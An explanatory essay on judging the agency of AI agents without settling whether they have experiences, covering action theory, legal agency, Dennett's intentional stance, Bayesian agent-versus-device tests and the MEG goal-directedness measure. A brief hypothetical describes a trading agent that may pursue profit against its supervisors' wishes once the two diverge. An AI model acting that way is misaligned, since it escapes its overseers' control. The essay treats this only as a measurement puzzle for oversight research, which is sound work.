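# Assessing the agency of deployed AI systems without deciding whether they have experiences

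## Agency, experience, responsibility and liability

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. A creature or system has experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that creature or system, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache. Healthy adult humans have both agency and experience, so everyday speech rarely needs to distinguish them, but the distinction matters for AI systems that plan, spend money and send messages. There is no accepted test for whether such a system feels anything, yet companies, courts and regulators already have to decide how closely to supervise it and who is responsible for what it does. Much recent work on AI agency therefore tries to assess what these systems do while leaving the question of experience open.

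Most of the systems in dispute are language-model agents. To build one, an engineer takes a language model, a program that continues text, and gives it tools, a memory and instructions so that it can carry out a task over many steps. The model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a typical request, in which a user asks an agent to plan and book a two-week trip to Bora Bora and later finds the whole trip booked and paid for. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that ordinary people began early in 2026 to let agents manage their calendars, read and write their files, control their browsers and run scripts. In *How agents are transforming work*, OpenAI estimates that in May 2026 more than 70% of users of Codex, its agent,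 gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year. Anthropic examined about 400,000 sessions with its own agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026, and reports that users spent a falling share of sessions on debugging and moved toward running code, analysing data and writing documents. People still mostly set the goal and leave the means to the system. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) compares this to a passenger in a driverless taxi naming a destination without specifying each turn.

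### Four questions

In 2022 Air Canada's customer-service chatbot wrongly told a customer he could get a discount. The airline refused to honour it, and the customer went to a civil tribunal in British Columbia. As Desai and Riedl recount, Air Canada suggested in its defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline liable, without needing to determine whether the chatbot pursued goals or felt anything.

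The airline's defence conflated four questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the system pursues goals, and both its behaviour and its internal workings are evidence on that. The second is whether it feels anything. Behaviour is much weaker evidence here, since a system might conceivably do everything a feeling creature does and feel nothing. The third is whether anyone can fittingly blame it, which is a question of moral responsibility. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, separates responsibility even from free will, on the ground that free will is a descriptive and explanatory notion while responsibility is a normative one. The fourth is who is liable, meaning who has a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. Legislators and judges can place that duty wherever they find good reason to.

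Agency, experience, responsibility and liability do not always go together. A dog pursues goals and almost certainly feels pain, but few people think it deserves blame in the way an adult human does. An employer may owe compensation for an employee's wrong without having done anything wrong itself. Maritime law sometimes makes a ship liable (DeMott, *Agency Law in Cyberspace*), although a ship has no goals or feelings. With AI, the developer who built the model, the deployer who put it into service (Air Canada, in the chatbot case) or the user who gave it the task may be accountable, meaning that they must explain what happened and face the consequences, whether or not the system has experiences.

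### Actions, beliefs and desires

Philosophers usually mean something narrower by "action" than what fire does to a log when it burns it. Most start from the work of Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963), who tied action to intention. A person who flips a switch to turn on the light may also unknowingly alert a burglar. On this view, alerting the burglar is still something the person did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

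Davidson then explained what makes an action intentional. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* presents it, Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus cuts hair. Davidson called such a pair, a desire for an end and a belief about how to reach it, the primary reason for the action. Suppose Larry also wanted cream soda and believed that Gus sold it, but didn't go for that reason. That pair would make equally good sense of the visit. Davidson held that the haircut pair is Larry's reason because it caused him to go.

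This causal account became the standard theory of action. Anscombe also focused on intention, but she identified intentional actions as those to which a special sense of the question "Why?" applies, and she gave a central place to the agent's own knowledge of what she is doing. Davidson himself noticed a well-known gap in the causal account. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hand slips. His belief and desire have caused the movement, but he has not acted. For a movement to be an action, the belief and desire must cause it "in the right way", and philosophers have not agreed on what that requires.

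The theory does not mention feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, a being can act intentionally if it is functionally organised so that its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right events in the right way. Davidson did not require the agent to be aware of those states at the time. He held that someone who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste acts intentionally, provided that they would have reasoned from the relevant attitudes to the action had they been aware of them. A belief can therefore help cause an action without the agent attending to it, but this leaves open whether only a creature with experiences can have beliefs.

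Philosophers disagree about whether beliefs and desires require experience. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) describes two positions. On the first, a belief is any state that functions to represent how things are, and a desire is any state that functions to represent how they ought to be. On the second, representing the world in these ways must feel like something to count as believing or desiring. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez took a position close to the second when he wrote about companies. According to Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), he held that real intentions reside in conscious minds and that anything else has them only "as if". List prefers thin definitions that assume as little as possible, so that any link between agency and experience has to be argued for rather than built into the definitions.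 Davidson's reasoning about Larry doesn't settle which position is right, because Larry's belief and desire about the haircut cause his visit whether or not wanting a haircut has to feel like anything. The disagreement is about the nature of belief and desire, and doesn't require changing the theory of action.

### Acting without feeling, and feeling without acting

The best-known candidate for an agent without experience is the corporation. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, defines an agent as a system that represents its environment, represents how it would like that environment to be, and can intervene on the basis of both. Unlike the shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket, a firm can meet this definition because it has forecasts and targets, and it hires, sells and invests in light of them. Economists model firms as agents with some success, which List considers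 a good but defeasible reason to count them as real agents. Yet it seems odd to suppose that a firm has experiences of its own, such as headaches, over and above those of its staff.

Philosophers dispute both that corporations are agents and that they lack experience. Velasquez denied that corporations act, because he held that every corporate action originates in some member. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that materialist criteria for consciousness broad enough to include small mammals and intelligent aliens would probably include the United States too. List's argument that groups lack experience relies on integrated information theory, which he acknowledges is controversial, and Kramer later reopened the question in *What it might be like to be a group agent*. The corporation is therefore a plausible but unproven case of agency without experience.

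Conversely, a being can have experiences with little agency. A patient who wakes during surgery while still paralyzed by a muscle relaxant hears the surgeons, may feel the knife, and wants to signal, but cannot act on the world. She keeps some agency because she can direct her attention or decide to count the seconds, which many philosophers regard as mental actions. A case of experience without any agency has to be imaginary. List suggests a passive "experience machine" that undergoes sensations but never chooses or controls anything.

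The word "conscious" can hide the distinction because it also has a purely functional use. In this sense, detectives are conscious of a fact when they know it and can use it. List notes that the FBI as a body can be aware of information in the same sense. An AI system that tracks its own progress and reports on it has some awareness of this kind. Whether it has experiences is a separate question, as is whether it has sentience, the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences.

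### Minimal, intentional and reflective agency

Agents differ in how much happens between what they sense and what they do. Long and colleagues describe a series of levels as part of an argument about AI welfare, but the levels are useful without that argument.

Minimal agency is the capacity to learn from feedback and to select outputs so as to pursue goals. A simple program that learns to play tic-tac-toe has it. Long and colleagues consider this too weak for their purposes and start their list of levels of agency above it, although Sebo, one of the two lead authors, included a minimal level in a May 2026 talk that Facal (2026) summarises in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. Writers who use the notion do not generally make experience a condition of it. Some treat it as a clue to experience, and it appears on a list of possible indicators of consciousness that Long and colleagues reproduce,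 but a system could have minimal agency and feel nothing. Some biologically minded philosophers use the same phrase more strictly, for organisms that maintain themselves through metabolism, which includes bacteria and excludes present machines. They require life but do not mention felt experience.

An intentional agent has beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs represent what is, desires what ought to be, and intentions what to do, and together they turn perception into behaviour. Davidson's theory describes this kind of agency. The dispute about experience is sharpest here, because anyone who thinks that beliefs and desires must be felt will deny that something that feels nothing can be an intentional agent.

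Reflective agency adds attitudes toward one's own attitudes. A smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes she did not want it is a reflective agent. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that this capacity separates persons from other agents. Since reflective agency includes intentional agency, the same dispute applies to it. It is also more closely tied to theories of consciousness, several of which give an important role to metacognition, a system's ability to model its own thinking. A machine that could endorse or reject its own desires would already have something those theorists look for. Long and colleagues place rational agency at the highest level. A rational agent can also ask whether its attitudes are justified and adopt principles as rules of conduct. Many philosophers think moral responsibility begins only at this level.

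### The agent in law

Lawyers use the word "agent" in a different sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, defines agency in section 1.01 as a relationship of trust between two persons, in which the agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the principal assents to this. For example, when an estate agent signs a contract for a seller, the contract binds the seller.

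The legal test for agency concerns assent and control, and capability hardly matters. DeMott gives the example of a minor, who may bind an adult principal to a contract that the minor could not make for himself or herself. In another case she discusses, a sponsor had paid $8,000 toward a website, but the court found that the operator was not the sponsor's agent because the sponsor had no right to control what the operator published. A computer program, however capable, cannot be a party to an agency relationship because it is not a person who can hold rights and owe duties. DeMott classes it with typewriters and fax machines. American legislation uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that initiates or responds to transactions without a person's review, but the official commentary on the uniform act that defines the term describes such a program as its user's tool.

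The shared word "agent" can therefore mislead. An employer may escape liability when an employee goes off on what lawyers call a frolic of his own. DeMott explains that a user has no such escape when a program malfunctions, because the malfunction has the same consequences for the user as any other tool's. Someone who takes "AI agent" in the legal sense might expect otherwise. Nor does a program's legal status as a tool show that it pursues no goals. Desai and Riedl distinguish agents in computer science, which are instruments that add to what people can do, from agents in law, who extend the principal's legal personality.

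### Policies, utility functions, causal graphs and interventions

Researchers who try to define agency precisely rely on a few technical terms, which a robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call such a machine an agent, as long as one keeps its limits in mind.

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, such as "run if the sensor reads dusty, otherwise stay docked". The rule can involve chance, as in "if the sensor reads dusty, run nine times out of ten".

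A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose a floor that is clean in the evening scores 1, a dirty floor scores 0, and 0.2 is subtracted for electricity whenever the machine runs. Suppose also that the floor is dusty on half of all mornings, the sensor is accurate, and a run always cleans the floor. Running only when the sensor reads dusty then scores 0.8 on dusty days and 1 on the others, an average of 0.9. Running every day averages 0.8 and never running averages 0.5, so the first policy is the best of the three under this utility function.

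The policy describes what the machine does, and the utility function provides a standard for judging that behaviour. The utilities need not appear in the machine's code, and even where they do, a description of the machine can omit them. List gives the example of a chess computer that picks whichever move scores highest on its objective function. He notes that one could equally describe the computer as following a fixed rule from each position to the next, without mentioning goals or choice. But he adds that if someone needs the objective function to state the rule, they may not have eliminated the goals.

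A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows show which variables directly affect which others. In the vacuum cleaner's graph, arrows run from morning dust to the sensor reading, from the reading to the motor, and from the motor to evening dust. Another arrow runs directly from morning dust to evening dust, because dust that nobody removes remains there.

An intervention changes a system from outside to see what happens, either by setting a variable or by changing how it depends on others. Suppose an engineer forces the sensor to read "dusty" on a morning when the floor is clean. The motor starts, but the floor gets no dustier. A "dusty" reading is normally evidence of dust on the floor, but not when the engineer has forced it. The engineer could also fit a brush that picks nothing up, which changes how evening dust depends on the motor without changing the rest of the graph.

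List uses a closely related idea to say when an agent controls its own actions. In his example, his intention to vote "yes" in a committee is the cause of his arm going up if the arm would have stayed down without the intention, and would still have gone up with it in other, similar circumstances. A researcher could try the same test on an AI system by altering a goal-like state inside it, holding everything else fixed, and watching whether its actions change to match.

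## Agency as what best predicts a system's behaviour

Testing an AI system by altering a goal-like state inside it requires finding that state first. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that an observer could establish what a system believes and wants without examining its internal workings. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as though it had them. AI researchers have since expressed this idea mathematically, first to calculate the probability that a system is an agent, and later to score how strongly its behaviour is directed at a goal.

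### The physical, design and intentional stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the idea with the example of a person playing chess against a computer. He describes three strategies, or stances, that the player could use to predict the computer's next move. In the physical stance, she examines the machine's physical state and applies the laws of nature, tracing the electricity through the circuits to work out the move. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. People mostly take the physical stance toward a computer when something has gone wrong, for example when they predict that it won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

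Someone who takes the design stance towards a game-playing machine ignores its materials and assumes that it will work as its designers intended. With a copy of the program, she could follow the instructions herself and arrive at the same move. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at it, without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. A clock full of liquid helium won't behave as its designers intended, so predicting its behaviour requires physics.

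Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a chess computer treats it as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given the information it has, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. She predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires in light of those beliefs. The computer has a record of the board and its purpose is to win, so she expects it to play the best move she can find for it. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

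The intentional stance saves the most work of the three stances but is also the riskiest. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine malfunctions, while an intentional prediction can fail even when the machine works perfectly, because a game-playing program may play badly. Dennett advises assuming perfect rationality at first and revising downward as the system makes mistakes. For beliefs, the starting assumption is that the system believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. A mouse that can see a cat on the left and cheese on the right will therefore believe that they are there, and anyone can predict that it will go right.

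None of these steps refers to experience. Dennett noted that people successfully treat chess computers as having beliefs and desires without first considering whether the computers are conscious. In 1971 he also set aside whether the computer "really" has beliefs, since a player who speaks only of its stored information and goal specifications will make the same predictions. Ten years later he took a stronger position, writing that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

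The stronger position counts many things as agents. Dennett applies the strategy to clams, which keep their shells shut until they are convinced that danger has passed, and to thermostats, which turn off the boiler when they come to believe that the room is warm enough. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a second-best path. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter requirement, that attributing goals to a system should unify behaviours that a mechanical description leaves unconnected. An animal looks for food in many ways in response to many sights and smells. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett doubts that physiology alone would reveal what these behaviours have in common, whereas describing them as food-seeking does. A thermostat responds to one kind of input with one kind of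 output, so a mechanical description already unifies its behaviour without mentioning goals.

### Are the patterns real?

Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and philosophers objected for opposite reasons. Peter Smith argued that centres of gravity are only useful simplifications and that claims about them are strictly false, while Fred Dretske argued that they are perfectly real. The dispute reflected a more general suspicion that beliefs are a convenient fiction if they exist only for someone who adopts a certain predictive strategy.

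Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, responded with an account of what makes any pattern real. He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots, in which runs of ten black dots alternated with runs of ten white ones to form five black bars. He added a different amount of random noise to each picture, so that the bars were almost perfect in one and invisible in another. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If there is little noise, a shorter message can give the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. In the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that this message is no shorter. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, even if no one ever notices the pattern or finds that description.

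He then applied the criterion to the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is either on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and any other cell goes off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly. Larger shapes also appear, such as the "glider", a group of five cells that travels diagonally. Mathematicians have proved that such shapes could be used to build a general-purpose computer. By one estimate, a computer of this kind that also copies itself would fill about ten trillion cells.

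Suppose a computer built in Conway's Game of Life is playing chess against itself. An observer who knows only the rule has to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks to predict what happens next. An observer who realises that the cells are playing chess can look for White's best move. This prediction will sometimes be wrong, since the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine, but it takes far less effort. Dennett thinks that people predict each other in the same way every day. It is easy to predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, but hopeless to predict it by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles. Astrology also offers patterns in human affairs, but Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on them.

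Dennett, who called his position mild realism, concedes that there may be no deeper fact about which of two competing theories describes a person's real beliefs, because her behaviour may contain two different patterns that are equally real. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a theory of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her well over the long run, but they disagree in some cases, including whether she will decide to kill herself, and each man puts his own failures down to noise. The concession could matter a good deal for an AI agent. One observer might take a trading agent to want profit, and another might take it to want whatever its supervisors will approve. If both predicted ordinary trading well, Dennett's account would allow that neither was wrong, even though they would expect different things the first time a profitable trade was one the supervisors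 would reject.

### From useful prediction to real agency

Many people will feel that Dennett still makes agency depend partly on the observer. List shares this worry, so he keeps Dennett's test but changes its role. For Dennett, being an intentional system just means being predictable in this way, whereas List treats being well explained in this way as evidence that a system is an agent, which is a further fact about it. He compares this to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but isn't the ability itself. Physicists reason similarly when they infer that gravity exists from how much it explains.

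A critic might reply that an AI system only executes an algorithm, and that talk of its goals is a handy summary of what the algorithm does. List answers that the same argument would rule out human agency, since a person is also a physical system in which neurons fire. A correct description of someone's neurons doesn't make it wrong to say that she voted for a party because she liked its policies, and for some purposes the second description explains more.

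List's version is stricter than Dennett's about simple machines. An intentional explanation counts as evidence of agency only when it is clearly better than the alternatives, and the evidence is strongest when the explanation is indispensable. A thermostat fails this test because a mechanical explanation works just as well and is arguably simpler, and List thinks a basic chess computer fails for the same reason. He thinks many current AI systems do better, because a description of their low-level algorithms would miss most of what they can do. One objection is that a language model may give inconsistent answers to differently worded versions of the same question, which suggests it has no stable beliefs. List borrows a response from the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict text could still acquire accurate representations of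 the world, since these would help it to predict. Whether a particular model has them is largely an empirical question.

The comparison with gravity is persuasive only if the intentional explanation succeeds because of something about the system, not because people find the alternatives too difficult. List suggests that a system may be so complex that non-intentional explanations become practically infeasible. The intentional explanation must also predict a great deal by itself. Nobody can predict a storm molecule by molecule, but this doesn't show that storms have goals, and attributing goals to them predicts little. Non-intentional explanations that are infeasible today may become feasible once researchers understand neural networks better. List can accept this, because evidence of agency can weaken without the agency itself changing, but any finding of agency made this way is provisional.

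### Agent or device: a Bayesian comparison

List compares intentional and mechanical explanations informally. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already shown how a computer could make such a comparison and produce a probability. They describe a system as a "device" by giving a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and as an "agent" by giving a goal and working out which outputs would best achieve it. Every physical system fits both descriptions to some extent, so the question is which better explains what the system did.

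Three examples from Dennett illustrate the idea. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is at the other extreme from the stone. The network plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

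The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Orseau and colleagues start by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half. They then work out how likely the observed behaviour would be if the system were a device, averaging over all the devices under consideration, and how likely it would be if the system were an agent, averaging over all the goals under consideration. The result is

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

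Real agents make mistakes, so the agent hypothesis includes an error rate, ε. At each step the agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Orseau and colleagues average over all values of ε between 0 and 1, so they don't have to assume in advance how competent the agent is.

They tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small maze containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. An agent has one of four goals, each to reach a different balloon. A device reacts only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move. Six things can be in front of it and it has four possible last moves, which makes 24 situations and more than 100 trillion possible rules.

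For example, suppose the triangle has just moved right and then moves right through ten empty cells, and that each of these is the single best move for reaching the magenta balloon. If reaching that balloon is the goal, the formula gives the ten moves a probability of 1/11. The agent hypothesis averages over four possible goals, so it gives them a probability of at least 1/44. The device hypothesis gives them 1/286, because it initially gives every move in that situation the same probability, and its predictions change only as moves are observed. The ten moves therefore favour the agent hypothesis by more than six to one. If the triangle then turns corners on its way to the balloon, this advantage tends to grow, because the device's reaction to each new situation has to be estimated separately, while the agent's goal stays the same.

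In the trials, a triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon was classified as an agent, with a probability of only about one in a thousand that it was a device. One that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent, because so few paths reach that balloon. A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device with near certainty, as was one that turned whenever it met a wall, although an onlooker might have said it wanted to avoid walls.

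Another triangle headed for one balloon and changed course for a different one before arriving. Orseau and colleagues scored each hypothesis by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the triangle's path, so a lower score means a better prediction. The device hypothesis scored 64.5, an agent with one fixed goal scored 92.1, and an agent that may occasionally switch goals scored 30.3. An observer who had not considered agents that switch goals would therefore have classified the triangle as a device.

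The choice of prior probabilities has a similar effect. An obvious choice is to halve a program's weight for every extra bit of its length, so that simpler explanations count for more. But one of these programs is an interpreter that can take any goal and compute how an agent with that goal would behave. Describing an agent as a device therefore never takes more extra bits than the length of the interpreter, which limits how strong the case for agency can be. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. This creates the opposite problem, because the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time its planning takes and almost anything may start to look like an agent, so they propose an extra penalty on goals to compensate. They accept that the result depends on the observer. They call the definition "relative" in their subtitle, and they intend the probability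 to reflect the observer's background knowledge.

The method gave a more awkward result for a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps, classifying it as a device with probability 0.92. Both hypotheses predicted the triangle's moves worse than guessing that all four moves were equally likely. The device hypothesis scored 141.6 and the agent hypothesis 144.1, where lower is better, while guessing would have scored about 138.6. The method could choose only between the two hypotheses.

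### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. MEG comes in degrees, and a system that acts at random scores zero.

The method starts with a causal graph of the system and its surroundings, and turns it into a causal influence diagram by marking some variables as decisions and adding variables for utility. The main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right, so it either gets the cheese or doesn't. The mouse's movement is the decision, and the hypothesis is that the mouse receives a utility of +1 if it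 gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The predictions of this hypothesis must allow for mistakes, since a clumsy mouse may also want cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that a mouse could achieve, and for each one they pick the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random policy that achieves that average.

Maximising entropy avoids assuming anything beyond a system's goal and its level of success. Suppose that a mouse gets an average utility of 0.6, which means that it reaches the cheese 80% of the time. It might go the right way 80% of the time wherever the cheese is, or it might go the right way every time the cheese is on the right and only 60% of the time when it is on the left. Somebody who knew only that the mouse wanted cheese, and how successful it was, would have no reason to predict the second policy's bias to the right. The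 first policy has no such bias, and it has the highest entropy of any policy with that level of success.

For a single decision, all the policies chosen in this way have the same form. The probability of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

πᵦ(a | s) = exp(β · U(a, s)) ÷ Σ exp(β · U(b, s)),

where U(a, s) is the expected utility of the action and the sum runs over all the available actions *b*. These are known as soft-optimal policies. The number β, the rationality parameter, says how strongly utility affects the choice. When β is 0 the system acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. A negative β describes a system that tends to choose the worst action.

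The score is the accuracy of the best prediction that any of these policies can make, minus the accuracy of a random guess:

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ log πᵦ(a | s) − log(1/n) ].

Here π is the policy the system actually follows, E is the average over the actions it takes, and *n* is the number of actions available. If the system makes several decisions, one adds up the terms for each.

### The mouse in numbers

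Suppose a mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. A soft-optimal mouse goes toward the cheese with probability e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β). This predicts the real mouse best when it equals 0.8, which gives e^(2β) = 4 and β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A random guess gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, about 0.19.

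Predicting that the mouse would go to the cheese 90% of the time, rather than 80%, would have given an accuracy of −0.54 and a difference of only 0.15. Predicting that it would always go to the cheese would have given an accuracy of minus infinity, because the mouse sometimes doesn't. If a mouse does always go to the cheese, the best prediction has an accuracy of 0 and the mouse scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that goes to the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.37, nearly twice as much as one that goes 80% of the time.

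A mouse that always runs left is perfectly predictable, but it scores zero on MEG. It finds the cheese half the time, as it would by chance, so assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict what it does. MEG therefore measures only how much of the regularity in behaviour a particular goal accounts for.

### Computing the score

When a system makes a series of decisions, each action also affects what it can do later. MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm for Markov decision processes, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

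1. Choose a starting value for β.
2. Work backward from the last decision to calculate the value of each action in each state. This value is the immediate utility plus a "soft maximum" of the values available at the next step, which gives some weight to actions that are less than the best.
3. Turn these values into a soft-optimal policy using the formula above.
4. Subtract the average utility of this policy from the average utility of the system's real policy.
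5. Raise β if the real policy does better and lower it if the real policy does worse, in proportion to the difference.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until β stops changing, and then compute the score.

For the 80% mouse, suppose β starts at 0. The soft-optimal mouse then has an average utility of 0, while the real one has 0.6. If each step adds the full difference to β, the first step raises β to 0.6, where the soft-optimal mouse averages 0.54. Further steps soon bring β to 0.69. The method can't get stuck at another value, because prediction accuracy as a function of β has only one peak.

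Often nobody knows which utility function a system might be pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender suspected of influencing its users' preferences in some unknown direction. For such cases, they define MEG as the highest score for any utility function in some class, such as all those that depend on a chosen set of target variables. A second version of the algorithm represents the utility function by a neural network and adjusts the network together with β. This search may stop at a utility function that isn't the best one, so its result is a lower bound on MEG.

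An AI agent that follows users' instructions might book a trip to Bora Bora for one user and a trip to Oslo for another, so it is not consistently directed at either destination. MacDermott and colleagues note that the goal-directedness of such a system can be fully appreciated only if the instruction is included among the target variables. The agent's goal is then to match the result to the request.

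### Three properties and a theorem on intermediate goals

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three desirable properties. The first is scale invariance, which means that multiplying every utility by the same nonzero number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change the score. An earlier method lacks this property because it fixes β at 1. Under that method, a mouse that always finds the cheese seems to want it more if the utilities are +2 and −2 than if they are +1 and −1, although both pairs describe the same preference. MEG avoids this because β halves when the utilities double.

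Second, the score is bounded. Its minimum is zero, which a policy that chooses at random receives. Its maximum is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision, which a system reaches if it follows the only best policy for the utility function. Ten choices between two options allow a score of up to 6.9, compared with 0.69 for one such choice. The score measures the amount of evidence for a goal, and a longer task can provide more evidence, so comparing two systems' raw scores on tasks of different lengths would be misleading.

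The third is that a system always scores zero for a utility function it can't affect. If the mouse can't affect tomorrow's weather, every policy does equally well on a utility function that depends only on that weather. The policy with the highest entropy is then the random one, which by definition predicts no better than chance.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about intermediate goals. It implies that if the mouse's movements affect tomorrow's hunger only through whether it gets the cheese today, the mouse is at least as goal-directed toward the cheese as toward tomorrow's hunger. To prove the theorem, they take any utility function over the later outcome and assign each intermediate outcome the average utility that it leads to. Every policy then has the same expected utility as before, so the two utility functions make the same predictions. If the mouse's movements also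 affected its hunger in another way, such as by tiring it out, the theorem would no longer apply to the cheese alone. When the condition does hold, an observer can find evidence of long-term goals in short-term behaviour. In their example, a system with goals for next week must also appear to have goals for tomorrow.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind also pushes it up one square. The reward is +10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

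The first experiment used policies that choose the best action except for a fixed proportion of random ones. As this proportion rose from 10% to 50%, MEG for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and at 70% it was close to zero. MEG for an unknown utility function also fell, from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to 0.10. Both results are expected, because the more randomly a system acts, the harder it is to predict from any goal.

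The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is more surprising because both figures describe the same policy. It probably arises from how MEG models mistakes. MEG models agents as soft-optimal, which means they make a mistake less often when it would lose more points, whereas these policies slip just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. An agent that strongly wanted to avoid losing 10 points would very rarely slip there, so a high β predicts these slips badly. Orseau and colleagues' agents, by contrast, make mistakes regardless of the loss. The amount of goal-directedness an observer finds can therefore depend on what they assume about mistakes.

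In the second experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four.

| Squares in the goal | MEG, known reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

For the known reward, the score fell by more than half between one square and three, and then rose slightly. MacDermott and colleagues explain the overall decline by noting that when many policies reach the goal, reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was trying to. The score for an unknown utility function stayed high because the optimal agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. Its behaviour therefore looked aimed at only those squares, a goal that is harder to achieve by accident. In the first row, the neural network search found a score of 34.3,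 although the known reward alone gave 37.8, because the search gives only a lower bound.

### Limits of the measure

These grids are tiny, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that computing MEG may be intractable for systems with many variables. The algorithms also require running different policies in the system's environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. Running those policies is easy in a simulated grid but much harder for an AI agent that deals with real customers.

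A more basic problem is that the score depends on which variables the observer chooses. If the target variables include the system's own actions, and the class of utility functions is broad enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text would not be very informative. The observer would have to choose an effect of the text, such as whether a program runs or a customer gets a refund. Leaving out the variable that the system is really pursuing makes the score misleadingly low, and dividing the same outcome into finer categories can also change the score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise treating a high score as evidence of goal-directedness, but not treating a low score as evidence of its absence.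 Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

MEG also gives the same score to a system that minimises a utility function as to one that maximises it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, just like one that always runs toward it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently finding it. They add that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. Anyone using MEG to check whether an AI system pursues a harmful outcome would need that change, because otherwise a system that reliably prevents the outcome would look as dangerous as one that pursues it.

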